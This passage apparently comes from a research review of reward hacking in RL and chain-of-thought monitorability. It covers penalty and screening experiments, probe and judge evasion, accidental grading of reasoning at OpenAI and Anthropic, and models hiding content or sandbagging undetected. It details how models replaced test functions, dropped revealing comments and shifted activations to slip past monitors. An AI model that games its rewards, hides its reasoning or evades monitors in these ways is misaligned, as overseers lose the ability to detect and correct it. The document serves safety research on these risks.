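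The penalty makes the lookup list less likely, but it also lowers the group's average reward from 0.75 to 0.5, which doubles the missed hack's advantage from 0.25 to 0.5. Screening raises that advantage less, to 0.33, but does nothing to discourage the lookup list. Only the repaired grader gives both hacks a negative advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change this ordering, since the missed hack's advantage then rises from 0.58 to 1.00 with the penalty and to 0.71 with screening.

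The harm from a missed hack depends on why the detector missed it. If the detector's errors are random, caught and missed hacks look alike, so the −0.5 advantage for caught hacks and the +0.5 advantage for missed ones cancel over many groups. If it always misses the same kind of hack, the model can learn to produce that kind.

### A loophole that a small model finds by itself

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested penalties and screening in 670 training runs. They wanted hacks that a model discovers without any prompting or preparatory fine-tuning, so they built three environments for Qwen3-4B, a small open model:

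| Environment | Intended task | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Solve LeetCode problems | The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the code, and a model that defines its own run_tests() replaces the real one |
| Medical chat | Give the same advice as a physician | A wrong answer earns half the reward if it agrees with the patient's own suggestion |
| Biography | Write an accurate, detailed and well-written paragraph | Detail counts double, so a long list of invented facts scores well |

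*Steering RL Training* (December 2025), an earlier blog post by the same researchers, introduced the coding environment. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. It discovered the loophole within 80 to 100 steps in every run, and after 200 steps it hacked 79% of the time. In another 14% of cases it solved the problem but still replaced the tests. Some replacement tests did nothing, some printed results without checking them, and others expected the same wrong answers that the model's code produced.

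They compared four kinds of detector. The first used the true labels, and the second used the true labels with a fixed share flipped at random to simulate a less accurate detector. The third was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The fourth was a judge, a second language model that reads the output and scores it for signs of hacking.

In the blog post, penalties and screening both nearly eliminated hacking when they used true labels, and the models solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole. A penalty from a probe with only 80% accuracy prevented hacking in all three of its runs. Results were less encouraging in the 2026 paper, which used ten runs per condition and trained for twice as long in the coding environment. Most runs penalised using the ordinary probe or judge still ended in hacking. Honest performance ended slightly above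 the untrained model's under the judge and slightly below it under the probe.

### How accurate does a detector have to be?

Wong and colleagues explain their results with simulated detectors by comparing expected rewards. In the coding environment, passing the tests earns 3 points, code that compiles earns 0.5, and the penalty is 3. A hack therefore earns 0.5 if caught and 3.5 if missed, so with a detector that is right 90% of the time it earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average. At the point where hacking usually increases sharply, about 35% of honest attempts succeed. After subtracting the expected penalty from false alarms, an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 on average, more than a hack.

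The same arithmetic works for any detector. Let $s$ be the share of honest attempts that succeed and $w$ the size of the penalty as a multiple of the reward for passing. If false alarms hit successful and failed attempts equally often, honest work pays better than hacking when

$$s > 1 - w\,(\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1)$$

TPR and TNR are the detector's true positive and true negative rates. Putting the paper's pre-training figures into this formula, with $w = 1$, gives these break-even points:

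| Detector | TPR | TNR | Honest success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 0.90 | 0.90 | 20% |
| Judge (Qwen3-235B) | 0.67 | 0.97 | 36% |
| Probe trained on general examples of deception | 0.51 | 0.90 | 59% |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 0.70 | 0.70 | 60% |

By this measure, the judge should protect much better than the simulated detector with 70% accuracy. In training, however, the simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat both the judge and the probe. The calculation assumes that accuracy stays fixed. This holds for the simulated detectors, whose random errors contain no pattern to learn, but the judge and the probe became less accurate as the model changed.

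### How the surviving hacks got past the detector

Wong and colleagues used language models to list features of the hacks and checked which became more common when a judge penalised the model. With the penalty, 29% of hacks were followed by a section explaining the code, compared with 5% without it. The share of hacks with tests that printed neatly labelled examples rose from 5% to 21%. The judge missed hacks with either feature slightly more often, but the correlations with detection were tiny (about −0.03).

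Some features more relevant to monitoring became rarer. Without a penalty, 41.7% of hacks contained a comment admitting that the code was broken, incomplete or inefficient, compared with 5.6% under the judge's penalty. Remarks about the test function, such as a note that it was just a placeholder, fell from 37.4% to 12.5%. Such text had made hacks easier for the judge to catch, so the penalty favoured hacks without it. The judge could read these comments because they were part of the output, so they don't show what would happen to a separate chain of thought.

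The same changes also fooled other judges. In three runs where the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34%. More capable judges were harder to fool, even though all the judges had scored similarly before training. Models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for models trained against Qwen3-235B. Letting the judges reason before scoring helped one and hurt the other.

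A model can get past a probe in two ways. It can write hacks that the probe would have missed even before training, which Wong and colleagues call semantic evasion. Or training can change the activations themselves, so that the same text gets a lower score (representation evasion). They separated the two by running each text through both the trained model and the original one. Hacking first rose sharply through semantic evasion, and the activations shifted later. Deducting a penalty from the reward was enough to cause this shift, even though no gradient passed through the probe.

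The probe in the blog post probably did better because it had learned from hacks in the same environment. A similar probe tested in the 2026 paper also suppressed hacking, but the model's activations stayed in place only when the training run used the same random seed as one of the runs that had supplied the probe's examples. With new seeds, the activations drifted about as far as with the ordinary probe. Few developers could afford to train a model once to collect hacks and then repeat the identical run with a probe.

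In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never learned to hack, and its outputs looked normal throughout. The probe raised many false alarms at first, but the model's activations gradually shifted until these stopped. The share of hacks the probe caught in a separate test set fell from 89% to 48%. A developer who looked only at the hack rate would have missed this decline and called the run a success.

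This loss may be avoidable. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) used signals from a model's activations to shape the reward, and hacking stayed low in all three runs. When 553 labelled responses were replayed through the trained models, the original detectors still flagged nearly all the hacks with few false alarms. Direct penalties were less reliable in these experiments too.

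### Why screening can fail with perfect labels

When Wong and colleagues screened out every true hack, the model still ended up hacking in four of ten runs. No hack had contributed to an update, so the model must have learned to hack from something else.

This happened because their definition of a hack requires the code to fail the real tests, so a model that solves the problem and also replaces run_tests() hasn't hacked. It earns full reward, and every token of the rollout gets the same positive advantage, including those that replace the tests. Screening left these rollouts in, so models learned to replace the tests more often. A penalty would have counteracted this, because the hacks that get a negative advantage also replace the tests.

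When detectors are imperfect, the choice between penalising and screening depends on which detector developers use. Screening with a probe stopped the activations from drifting, presumably because lowering the probe's score on a hack gained the model nothing except having that hack counted. Hacks of the kind the probe already missed still got through. Screening with a judge brought no benefit. In the blog post's simulated tests, penalties prevented more hacking than screening at the same detector accuracy, but they did more damage to honest coding, because penalising wrongly flagged code pushes the model away from good code, while screening only ignores it.

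### Stronger penalties and easier problems

The break-even formula suggests two remedies, a larger penalty and a higher honest success rate. Wong and colleagues tried both.

Small or infrequent penalties did little to stop the model from learning to hack, so it didn't need to evade the detector. Larger and more frequent penalties suppressed hacking better, but they also gave the model a stronger incentive to evade the detector. When the penalty had double weight and rose in proportion to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only incorrect answers. Some of the collapsed models wrote a single line that returned the input unchanged, or a program that printed "Hello, world!".

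GRPO can reinforce even a pointless program, because if the probe penalises most of a group, a program it doesn't flag has an above-average reward. Only 12 of the 670 runs collapsed, and two of those had a different cause.

Training on easier problems reduced hacking without these side effects. On the standard set, where the untrained model solved 20% of problems, every run without a detector ended in hacking. On a set where it solved 49%, only 60% did, and hacking started about 70 steps later. Doubling the length of training on the easier set made almost no difference, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

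Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found the same dependence on honest reward in two other small models that could rewrite their tests. The models tried to hack at first, failed because their code didn't pass the tests they had written, and went back to honest attempts. When these earned too little reward, the models started hacking again, this time successfully. They did so sooner when Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. With easier problems, one model never went back to hacking.

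Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to the other two environments, using more sensitive detectors, easier problems and either a stronger judge or screening with the probe. In medical chat, these changes reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of performance. In the biography task, the improved judge suppressed hacking completely, while the improved probe reduced it by only 9 percentage points.

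The biography result also shows a loss of accuracy that the hack rate doesn't measure. The average correctness score was 0.23 before training and 0.49 after training without the loophole. With the loophole, it fell to 0.11 when there was no detector and rose to 0.32 with the best judge. The judge stopped the model from inventing facts wholesale but recovered only part of the accuracy that a better reward would have produced. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully removed hacking without some effect on performance, and that detectors can't replace careful environment design.

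### When the detector catches everything

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied penalties in a setting where hacks are easy to detect. The model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it returns a solution file and a test file. It can hack by making the tests always pass or by changing the numbers or the target. Every hack therefore involves tampering with a file, which a simple comparison with the original reveals.

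Only two of eight models learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. The others learned to solve more puzzles. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2% happened to be hacks. After this, some of them took up hacking during reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended with a hack rate of 96%. They used this model to compare four remedies:

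| Remedy | Effect on honest performance |
|---|---|
| Instructions not to tamper with the tests | Fell to zero with the stricter wording and settled near 40% with the milder one |
| Inoculation prompting | Fell early in training, then partly recovered |
| Hack penalties | Recovered and kept improving |
| Removing hacks from the fine-tuning data | Reached about 78%, the best result |

All four methods brought hacking below 20%. Unlike the others, inoculation prompting asks for the hack during training and drops the request afterwards, in the hope that the model will tie the behaviour to the instruction. It did so here, hacking almost every time during training and almost never once the instruction was gone. In *Steering RL Training*, the same method gave only modest protection, and results varied widely between runs.

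The penalty in Countdown-Code was mild. An honest solution earned 1, a failure 0 and a hack $1-p$, with $p$ set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, so a hack always earned more than an honest failure. In a group with one honest solution, one failure and two hacks, each hack gets an advantage of +0.125 at the smallest penalty, 0 at the middle one and −0.125 at the largest. This fits the finding that larger penalties worked better. But on a puzzle the model never solves honestly, all three penalties still reinforce the hack.

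Larger penalties also reduced hacking on tasks outside the training environment. On HumanEval, a standard set of short coding problems, the share of passing solutions that were hacks fell from 38% to 15%. On LeetCode problems, it fell from 14% to 3%.

Removing hacks from the fine-tuning data gave the best result because the model then had no examples of hacking to build on. This filtering requires a reliable check of every solution, but only once, before training starts. It wouldn't have helped the two models that discovered the hack for themselves.

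### Lowering advantages with an internal shortcut score

Wu and Tang's method, Advantage Modification, doesn't need examples of the hack. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about situations outside coding, with one sentence in each pair describing a shortcut and the other describing the proper approach. In one pair, someone judged by how many support tickets they close either closes them without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problem. The average difference between the model's activations on the two kinds of sentence gives a "shortcut" direction. A rollout's shortcut score $x_i$ measures how far its activations point in that direction. On coding tasks, this score separated hacks from other rollouts well.

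The more successful version of the method reduces the reward $r_i$ of any rollout that scores above its group's average:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \bar{x}}{\max(\text{sd}(x),\, 0.1)}, \qquad r_i' = r_i \left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{1 + e^{-z_i}}\right) \text{ if } z_i > 0$$

GRPO then computes the advantages from the reduced rewards. According to the paper, the score comes from the last token of the prompt, but this can't be literally right. All rollouts in a group share a prompt, so they would all have the same score and none would lose reward.

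Wu and Tang present the method as a discount, but at the setting they chose, $\alpha = 2$, it is a penalty. A successful hack earns 3.5 points. If it scores one standard deviation above average, it keeps 0.94 points at $\alpha = 1$, still more than the 0.5 for an honest failure that compiles. At $\alpha = 2$ its reward becomes −1.62. The hack rate of one model, Phi-4-mini, was 84% at the first setting and 24.9% at the second. The additive version, which subtracts $\alpha z_i$, would leave the same hack with 1.5 points at $\alpha = 2$, and it worked much less well:

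| Training | Phi-4-mini, hack rate | Phi-4-mini, LeetCode solved | Llama-3.2-3B, hack rate | Llama-3.2-3B, LeetCode solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole, no remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Shortcut direction blocked while the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Advantage Modification, additive | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
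| Advantage Modification, multiplicative | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No loophole | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The multiplicative version did better than the judge on both measures, but a quarter of Phi-4-mini's answers were still hacks. In training without a loophole, it reduced the share of problems Phi-4-mini solved only slightly, from 15.2% to 15.0%.

The results leave open whether the shortcut score stays reliable once training uses it. Wu and Tang found that the shortcut direction hardly changed during ordinary training or training with the loophole, but they checked this on models whose training did not reward a lower score. Wong and colleagues saw activations drift precisely when a penalty depended on them, and their runs were twice as long as Wu and Tang's 200 steps.

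### From the output to the reasoning

None of these experiments measured how penalties affect a monitor's ability to find hacks in the reasoning. Wong and colleagues switched Qwen's reasoning off. Khalifa and colleagues had their models reason before answering but reported only behaviour. Wu and Tang measured behaviour and activations. Solving more problems is at best indirect evidence of better reasoning, for the same reasons that apply to training on correct answers.

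The four-rollout example suggests how an output penalty could affect the reasoning. Suppose the reasoning behind the lookup list includes the sentence "the tests only use three years, so I can just list them", while the reasoning behind the divisible-by-4 program states the wrong rule. The detector reads only the code, but the penalty gives every token in the lookup-list rollout an advantage of −0.5 and every token in the divisible-by-4 rollout an advantage of +0.5. Over many groups, a sentence loses credit if it makes a detectable hack more likely. Openly planning to list the years does that, so training would discourage it even though no one has graded the reasoning.

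If a model stops planning hacks because it has stopped hacking, a monitor loses nothing. The danger is that the remaining hacks may be ones that need no stated plan. In an example from Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed to find a solution and then wrote that it would override the tests to guarantee a pass, which a monitor could easily catch. Khalifa and colleagues didn't report whether plans were stated as openly in the hacks that persisted under their penalties.

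Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that pressure on outputs has been seen to carry over into the chain of thought. The review says this plausibly matters more for monitorability than the small amount of accidental grading of reasoning it examined.

### Fewer hacks, but a larger share hidden

Researchers have measured reasoning directly in experiments that changed the prompt instead of the reward. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B the 164 problems in HumanEval with visible tests that were deliberately wrong. Code that passed these tests counted as a hack. A monitor, Claude Sonnet 4, read the reasoning for signs that the model was fitting its code to the tests or knew that they were wrong. The researchers tried eleven prompts, including these four:

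| What the prompt encouraged | Hack rate | Hacks the monitor caught | Missed hacks as a share of all solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding the expected answers | 23.1% | 93.7% | 1.5% |
| Following the tests over the description | 6.8% | 72.7% | 1.9% |
| Avoiding hard-coded answers | 4.0% | 61.5% | 1.5% |
| Working out carefully what the examples show | 3.7% | 41.7% | 2.2% |

The monitor missed a larger share of the hacks under prompts that produced fewer of them. The last column multiplies the hack rate by the share missed, and it shows that missed hacks stayed at around 2% of all solutions while the total hack rate varied sixfold. The milder prompts mostly removed hacks that the monitor would have caught.

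A penalty could have the same effect, but this experiment can't show that, because the model received no training between prompts. The counts are also small, since a hack rate of 3.7% is about six hacks per pass through the benchmark. The prompt with the stealthiest hacks told the model to treat the examples as a guide to what the problem meant, so some of those "hacks" may have been sincere attempts to follow wrong examples.

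The same researchers also tested whether inoculation prompting can protect the reasoning. They collected 130 hacks whose reasoning hid the problem with the tests and fine-tuned the model on them, with or without an instruction that asked for such behaviour. They then removed the instruction and tested the model:

| Instruction during fine-tuning | Hack rate | Hacks the monitor caught |
|---|---|---|
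| No fine-tuning | 4.7% | 49.7% |
| None | 5.4% | 33.6% |
| Write code that passes the given test but fails on most other inputs | 3.1% | 40.2% |
| Pass the tests and don't mention inconsistencies | 5.6% | 59.3% |

Fine-tuning without an instruction made hacks slightly more common and harder to catch. An instruction asking for the hack reduced hacking most, while one asking for silence about the tests made the remaining hacks easiest to catch. Because this was fine-tuning on a small set of examples, it is only weak evidence of what inoculation would do to the reasoning during reinforcement learning.

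## Has training damaged the monitorability of released models?

Researchers who test penalties on small models design the rewards themselves and can inspect every update. Commercial models go through much longer training, and outsiders know only what the companies publish about it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that they mistakenly let some graders read the reasoning. Both have also reported that newer models can do more without revealing it in their reasoning. The grading mistakes may have caused this change, but these reports alone don't show that they did.

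### Why graders should not read the reasoning

Models penalised for describing a behaviour in their chain of thought may stop describing it but continue the behaviour. This risk motivated OpenAI's May 2026 post, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*.

The leap-year task shows how this could happen. Suppose all four rollouts in a group submit the lookup list, but only two first state the plan to list the tested years. A grader that runs only the code gives each rollout a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and the model keeps stating the plan about as often as before. If the grader also reads the reasoning and subtracts 0.5 for stating the plan, the average reward falls to 0.75. The two rollouts that state the plan get an advantage of −0.25, and the two silent ones get +0.25. Since all four submit the same code, the update makes the model less likely to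 state the plan but no less likely to hack. An honest program in that group would get the same advantage as a silent hack.

A language model that grades the quality of replies may mark one down because something in the reasoning looks bad, even if the grader isn't being used to detect hacks. In the notation used earlier, the reward changes from $r(q,o)$ to $r(q,c,o)$, so a sentence in the reasoning can gain or lose credit for how it looks to the grader, regardless of its effect on the answer.

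Developers also want to keep some checks out of training. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a stress test of the monitor for its training runs. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably caught and asked it to rewrite them to be harder to detect. When the model had one attempt per hack, none of the hacks fell below the level at which Anthropic would treat them as a severe problem. When it had up to ten rounds of five variants and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% did.

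Anthropic calls the second condition unrealistically adversarial because it doesn't train its models against this monitor. That is fair, but training against a monitor would provide the same kind of feedback over far more rounds.

### The error at OpenAI

OpenAI built a system to detect automatically when a grader has access to the chain of thought. It ran the system over past training runs and found several cases, including in the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader with access scored 1.5% of the rollouts. These details come from Redwood Research, an AI safety group whose staff read a draft of OpenAI's post and published a review of it.

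OpenAI looked for damage in three ways. First, it compared the affected grader with a version that had no access to the reasoning. The two agreed about as often as two versions that both lacked access but had slightly different prompts. Second, it tracked a monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. The score comes from the OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, and Guan and colleagues have since released most of the datasets behind it. Third, OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

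Finally, OpenAI ran experiments that deliberately graded reasoning to see how much grading it takes to change what models write. The grading did not change the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of these experiments graded reasoning in more samples than the training of any affected model did.

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion that the damage was probably small. Its reviewer estimates that the evidence removes about 80% of the concern that news of the grading would otherwise have caused. A large effect on the grader, or on the model's general openness, would have shown up in these tests.

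### How a rare effect could escape the tests

Redwood is also concerned about reasoning that appears very rarely. Suppose the model mentions in its reasoning that it wants power for itself in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader marks down only those rollouts. The model might learn to leave out such remarks and otherwise reason as before.

The share of all rollouts in which this happens is

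$$1.5\% \times 0.1\% = 0.015 \times 0.001 = 1.5 \times 10^{-5}$$

or 15 in a million. Redwood's review prints $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$, which is ten times too high for this example. The printed figure is right for a different case that the review also considers, in which access to the reasoning changes the score in 1% of the affected rollouts.

Neither of OpenAI's main tests would be likely to show if the rare remarks disappeared. Redwood suggests that two blind graders with different prompts might disagree on 3% of rollouts. If each disagreement turns a score of 1 into 0 or the reverse, a further change in 0.1% of rollouts shifts the average score by 0.001. With that much noise, it would take around 120,000 rollouts scored by both graders for the shift to reach two standard errors. The monitorability score measures how well a monitor detects particular kinds of behaviour in a set of test scenarios,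 so it could miss the change if a model dropped its remarks about power but still described its reward hacks as openly as before.

Such a weak pressure could still matter because commercial training runs are large. Redwood guesses, very roughly, that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens. The rare-remark example would then affect about 150 million tokens and the 1% case about 1.5 billion. The reviewer assumes that the effect of a weak pressure grows in proportion to the number of rollouts, as it should for a plain policy gradient with small steps. If so, even a small fraction of a commercial run could exceed the total training in most published experiments on how grading affects reasoning. OpenAI's own experiments answer this objection for the properties they measured, but grading may change rare remarks at a different rate than common stylistic habits.

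The earlier account of credit assignment suggests another reason for concern. In the 98.5% of rollouts where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, a remark that doesn't affect the answer receives zero credit on average. Those rollouts therefore wouldn't offset a small pressure against such remarks, and its effect could accumulate.

Redwood's reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that the grading suppressed mentions of power-seeking or similarly worrying reasoning. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that they consider this scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. The staff may well have read enough traces to know whether such mentions occur. If one trace in a thousand contained one, a random sample of 3,000 traces would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

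The reviewer also doubts that the scenario would make harmful actions much harder to catch, since the model would probably still have to reason openly about carrying them out. Developers would instead lose evidence about what the model is like. A developer who found no sign of bad intentions in thousands of traces would be more reassured than the traces justify.

OpenAI could test the scenario more directly by adding such a remark to the reasoning of otherwise identical rollouts and checking whether the affected grader gives them lower scores. This wouldn't require waiting for the remark to occur naturally, which is rare, but it also wouldn't show how much the model had learned from any lower scores.

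### The error at Anthropic

Anthropic's accident involved a larger share of training. Anthropic reports that a technical error gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos Preview. In some cases the code passed it to preference models, which score response quality. The error affected only three kinds of task: using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and maths environments. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were also affected. Redwood gives the 8% figure for all three models, but Anthropic's document gives it only for Mythos Preview.

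Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning, but it considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. It published no comparison with a model trained without the error, so there is less evidence here than in OpenAI's case, even though the exposure was about five times as large.

The closest thing to a measurement is SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic calls a modest but notable change. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, so the increase may have nothing to do with grading. The same error had affected Opus 4.6, one of the earlier models that almost never succeeded.

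Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier mistakes of this kind. A separate error exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. The exposure for the older Claude Opus 4 seems to have resulted from confusion within Anthropic about whether avoiding it was a priority. The problem continued after Mythos Preview. According to a news item on Webull, Anthropic later estimated that at least 2.7% of episodes were affected for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and said that new controls should bring the share below 0.1%.

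Redwood argues that someone who read 100 random examples of what the graders received would probably have found the 8% error. The arithmetic supports this, but it also shows how quickly the method stops working as the share gets smaller:

| Share of episodes exposed | Where it occurred | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Mythos Preview | Over 99.9% | 36 |
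| 2.7% | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (at least) | 94% | 110 |
| 1.5% | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 78% | About 200 |
| 0.1% | Anthropic's new ceiling | 10% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | Earlier error in Opus 4.6 (at most) | 1% | About 30,000 |

These figures assume that the samples come from the whole run and that the reader knows what to look for. For small shares, Redwood suggests an automatic check that changes only the reasoning in a large sample of rollouts and measures whether the reward changes.

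The same article praised OpenAI for apparently having kept its graders from seeing the reasoning, but OpenAI later disclosed its own error. Redwood had pointed to how openly OpenAI's models described their bad intentions, which was reasonable evidence against heavy grading of the reasoning but couldn't rule out a small amount.

### Pressure that reaches the reasoning indirectly

Rewards for outputs can carry over to the reasoning, so training puts some pressure on the reasoning even if no grader sees it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks Claude models reveal much less of their thinking than OpenAI's models do, largely because of Anthropic's training, but he doesn't think the accidents are the main cause. He believes Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its reasoning and its answer and sometimes thinks in the answer, where graders are supposed to look. A reward for a polished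 answer then also rewards polished thinking. Anthropic reports the same behaviour in Mythos Preview and expects it may lead the model to state fewer secrets in its reasoning. Greenblatt's explanation is still a guess, because no one has compared two Claude models that differ only in this respect.

Reasoning habits can also pass from one model to the next, because both companies fine-tune new models on text written by older ones. Anthropic traces this chain back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning, and calls it the main indirect pressure it knows of. Some of the text had also passed through filters that had access to the reasoning. A commenter on Redwood's review pointed out that even traces from a perfectly monitorable model could do harm by teaching the new model that reasoning should look nice.

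The causes are harder to separate when a model is trained on an earlier model's reasoning traces. If grading made the earlier model's reasoning less open, its successor's reasoning would be less open too, even if no grader had ever read it. Knowing that reasoning was not graded in the latest training run is therefore only partly reassuring.

### Can models control what they write?

A model could evade a monitor by omitting revealing content from its reasoning while it works on a task. Researchers call a model's ability to shape its reasoning on request "chain-of-thought controllability". In March 2026, this ability looked reassuringly low.

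OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced more than 13,000 tasks for measuring how well models can control their reasoning. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase or to avoid certain relevant words. The score is the share of traces that comply. Thirteen leading models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling models they were being monitored raised the scores only slightly.

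Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and further training both reduced it. The control score of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on maths problems. On that evidence, reinforcement learning seemed to make deliberate concealment harder.

The picture changed with GPT-6 Astra. The blog post *astra is hard to monitor* quotes scores from the model's system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a release. For traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the scores were:

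| Model | Traces that followed the instruction | Odds of following it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 0.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 1.56 |

OpenAI attributes the drop in monitorability to greater intelligence, not to direct pressure on the reasoning or to the model's architecture. The post's author doubts that capability alone explains it, because the drop is too large for the earlier trend and nobody seems to have predicted it. The controllability results give this objection limited support. The odds rose about elevenfold from GPT-5.5 to Sol and about eightfold from Sol to Astra, so whatever raised them was probably at work before Astra. But two steps are too few to establish a trend, and they don't show the cause.

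The author's other objection is harder to answer. The March results suggested that reinforcement learning reduces control, yet control increased while OpenAI was doing more of it. OpenAI's November 2026 study of how monitorability changes over a model's development found that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, as can training on text written by other models. The results may differ because of the training tasks. OLMo's reinforcement learning used only maths tasks, which don't reward following instructions about style. Commercial training includes many tasks that reward following instructions, and the model may carry that skill over to its reasoning. This explanation would fit both findings, but it is speculation.

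Following an instruction about lowercase letters is also very different from hiding a plan. OpenAI calls its test a practical proxy, because the ideal test would need a model that pursues bad goals on its own. GPT-6 Astra's system card includes some tests that come closer to that ideal. When Astra knew that a monitor was reading its reasoning and it was doing something it shouldn't, it shortened its reasoning disproportionately and sometimes evaded monitors that saw only its reasoning. When instructed to, it could also deliberately underperform on a test without being caught, but it couldn't make its reasoning more informative when asked.

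Monitors that also saw Astra's actions remained much more reliable. They detected every attempt to secretly solve an unrelated maths problem. OpenAI concludes that Astra can't hide the steps of a long calculation inside ordinary text, and that evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning.

*astra is hard to monitor* argues that this goes too far, and compares the chain of thought to the notebook of someone plotting a revolution. Even if the secret police will read the notebook, the plotter can use it to write down train times, as long as the plot stays out. Similarly, a model could write out its reasoning for the harmless-looking parts of a harmful task. The objection seems right, because in the diagnosis experiment described earlier, models needed written reasoning but almost never acknowledged the influence of the patient's sex.

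### What models can do without writing anything

The other proxy in OpenAI's November study is no-reasoning capability, or no-CoT capability, which measures how hard a problem a model can solve when it must answer at once. A model that needs to write less gives a monitor less to read. The study links this capability mainly to pretraining and architecture.

Before any reinforcement learning, developers train a base model to predict the next token in a large body of text. Its perplexity measures how uncertain these predictions are. For a text of $N$ tokens,

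$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(z_t \mid z_{<t})\right)$$

A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A lower perplexity means the model predicts text better. OpenAI found that models built on base models with lower perplexity could do more without writing out their reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that this correlation is strong and asks all leading companies to publish it for their own models.

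This is bad news for monitoring, because pretraining aims to reduce perplexity. Developers can choose not to grade the reasoning, but they are unlikely to give up better base models. The evidence is correlational, and successive base models also differ in size and data. Still, a model that predicts text better has probably learned to do more work within each step.

Some architectural changes also increase this capability. GPT-6 Astra uses a small amount of recurrent depth, which means that its internal state passes through some layers more than once before it writes a token. This allows more steps of computation between tokens, which weakens the argument that long chains of reasoning have to pass through the text. OpenAI believes that the effect on Astra's monitorability has been minimal. *astra is hard to monitor* suggests that the effect is larger but reports no measurement of it.

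The two proxies show how much less open a model could become. OpenAI bases its prediction of declining monitorability on them, but acknowledges that neither measures monitorability itself. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and a model that can leave something out when instructed may never do so unprompted.

### The UK AI Security Institute's measurements

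The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from several companies before release, so its results don't depend on one developer's account. In May 2026 it published a forecast of how the foundations of oversight might erode, and in December it reported what it had measured since. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) introduces the results, and the accompanying technical report by Taylor and colleagues presents them in full. The figures here come from a summary by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

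AISI measured no-reasoning capability with maths problems, rating each by how long a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems rated at about 40 minutes without writing any working. No model tested earlier had managed more than about 6 minutes. This looks like a sudden jump, unlike the rise in controllability. Astra's system card gave an earlier AISI estimate of about 30 minutes. AISI warned then that the model might have seen some of the test problems in training. If it had, the true figure would be lower.

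Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though doing so over tens of thousands of words was still difficult for them. AISI observed this only when it told the models to omit the content, and it gives no figure for how often models do so in ordinary use.

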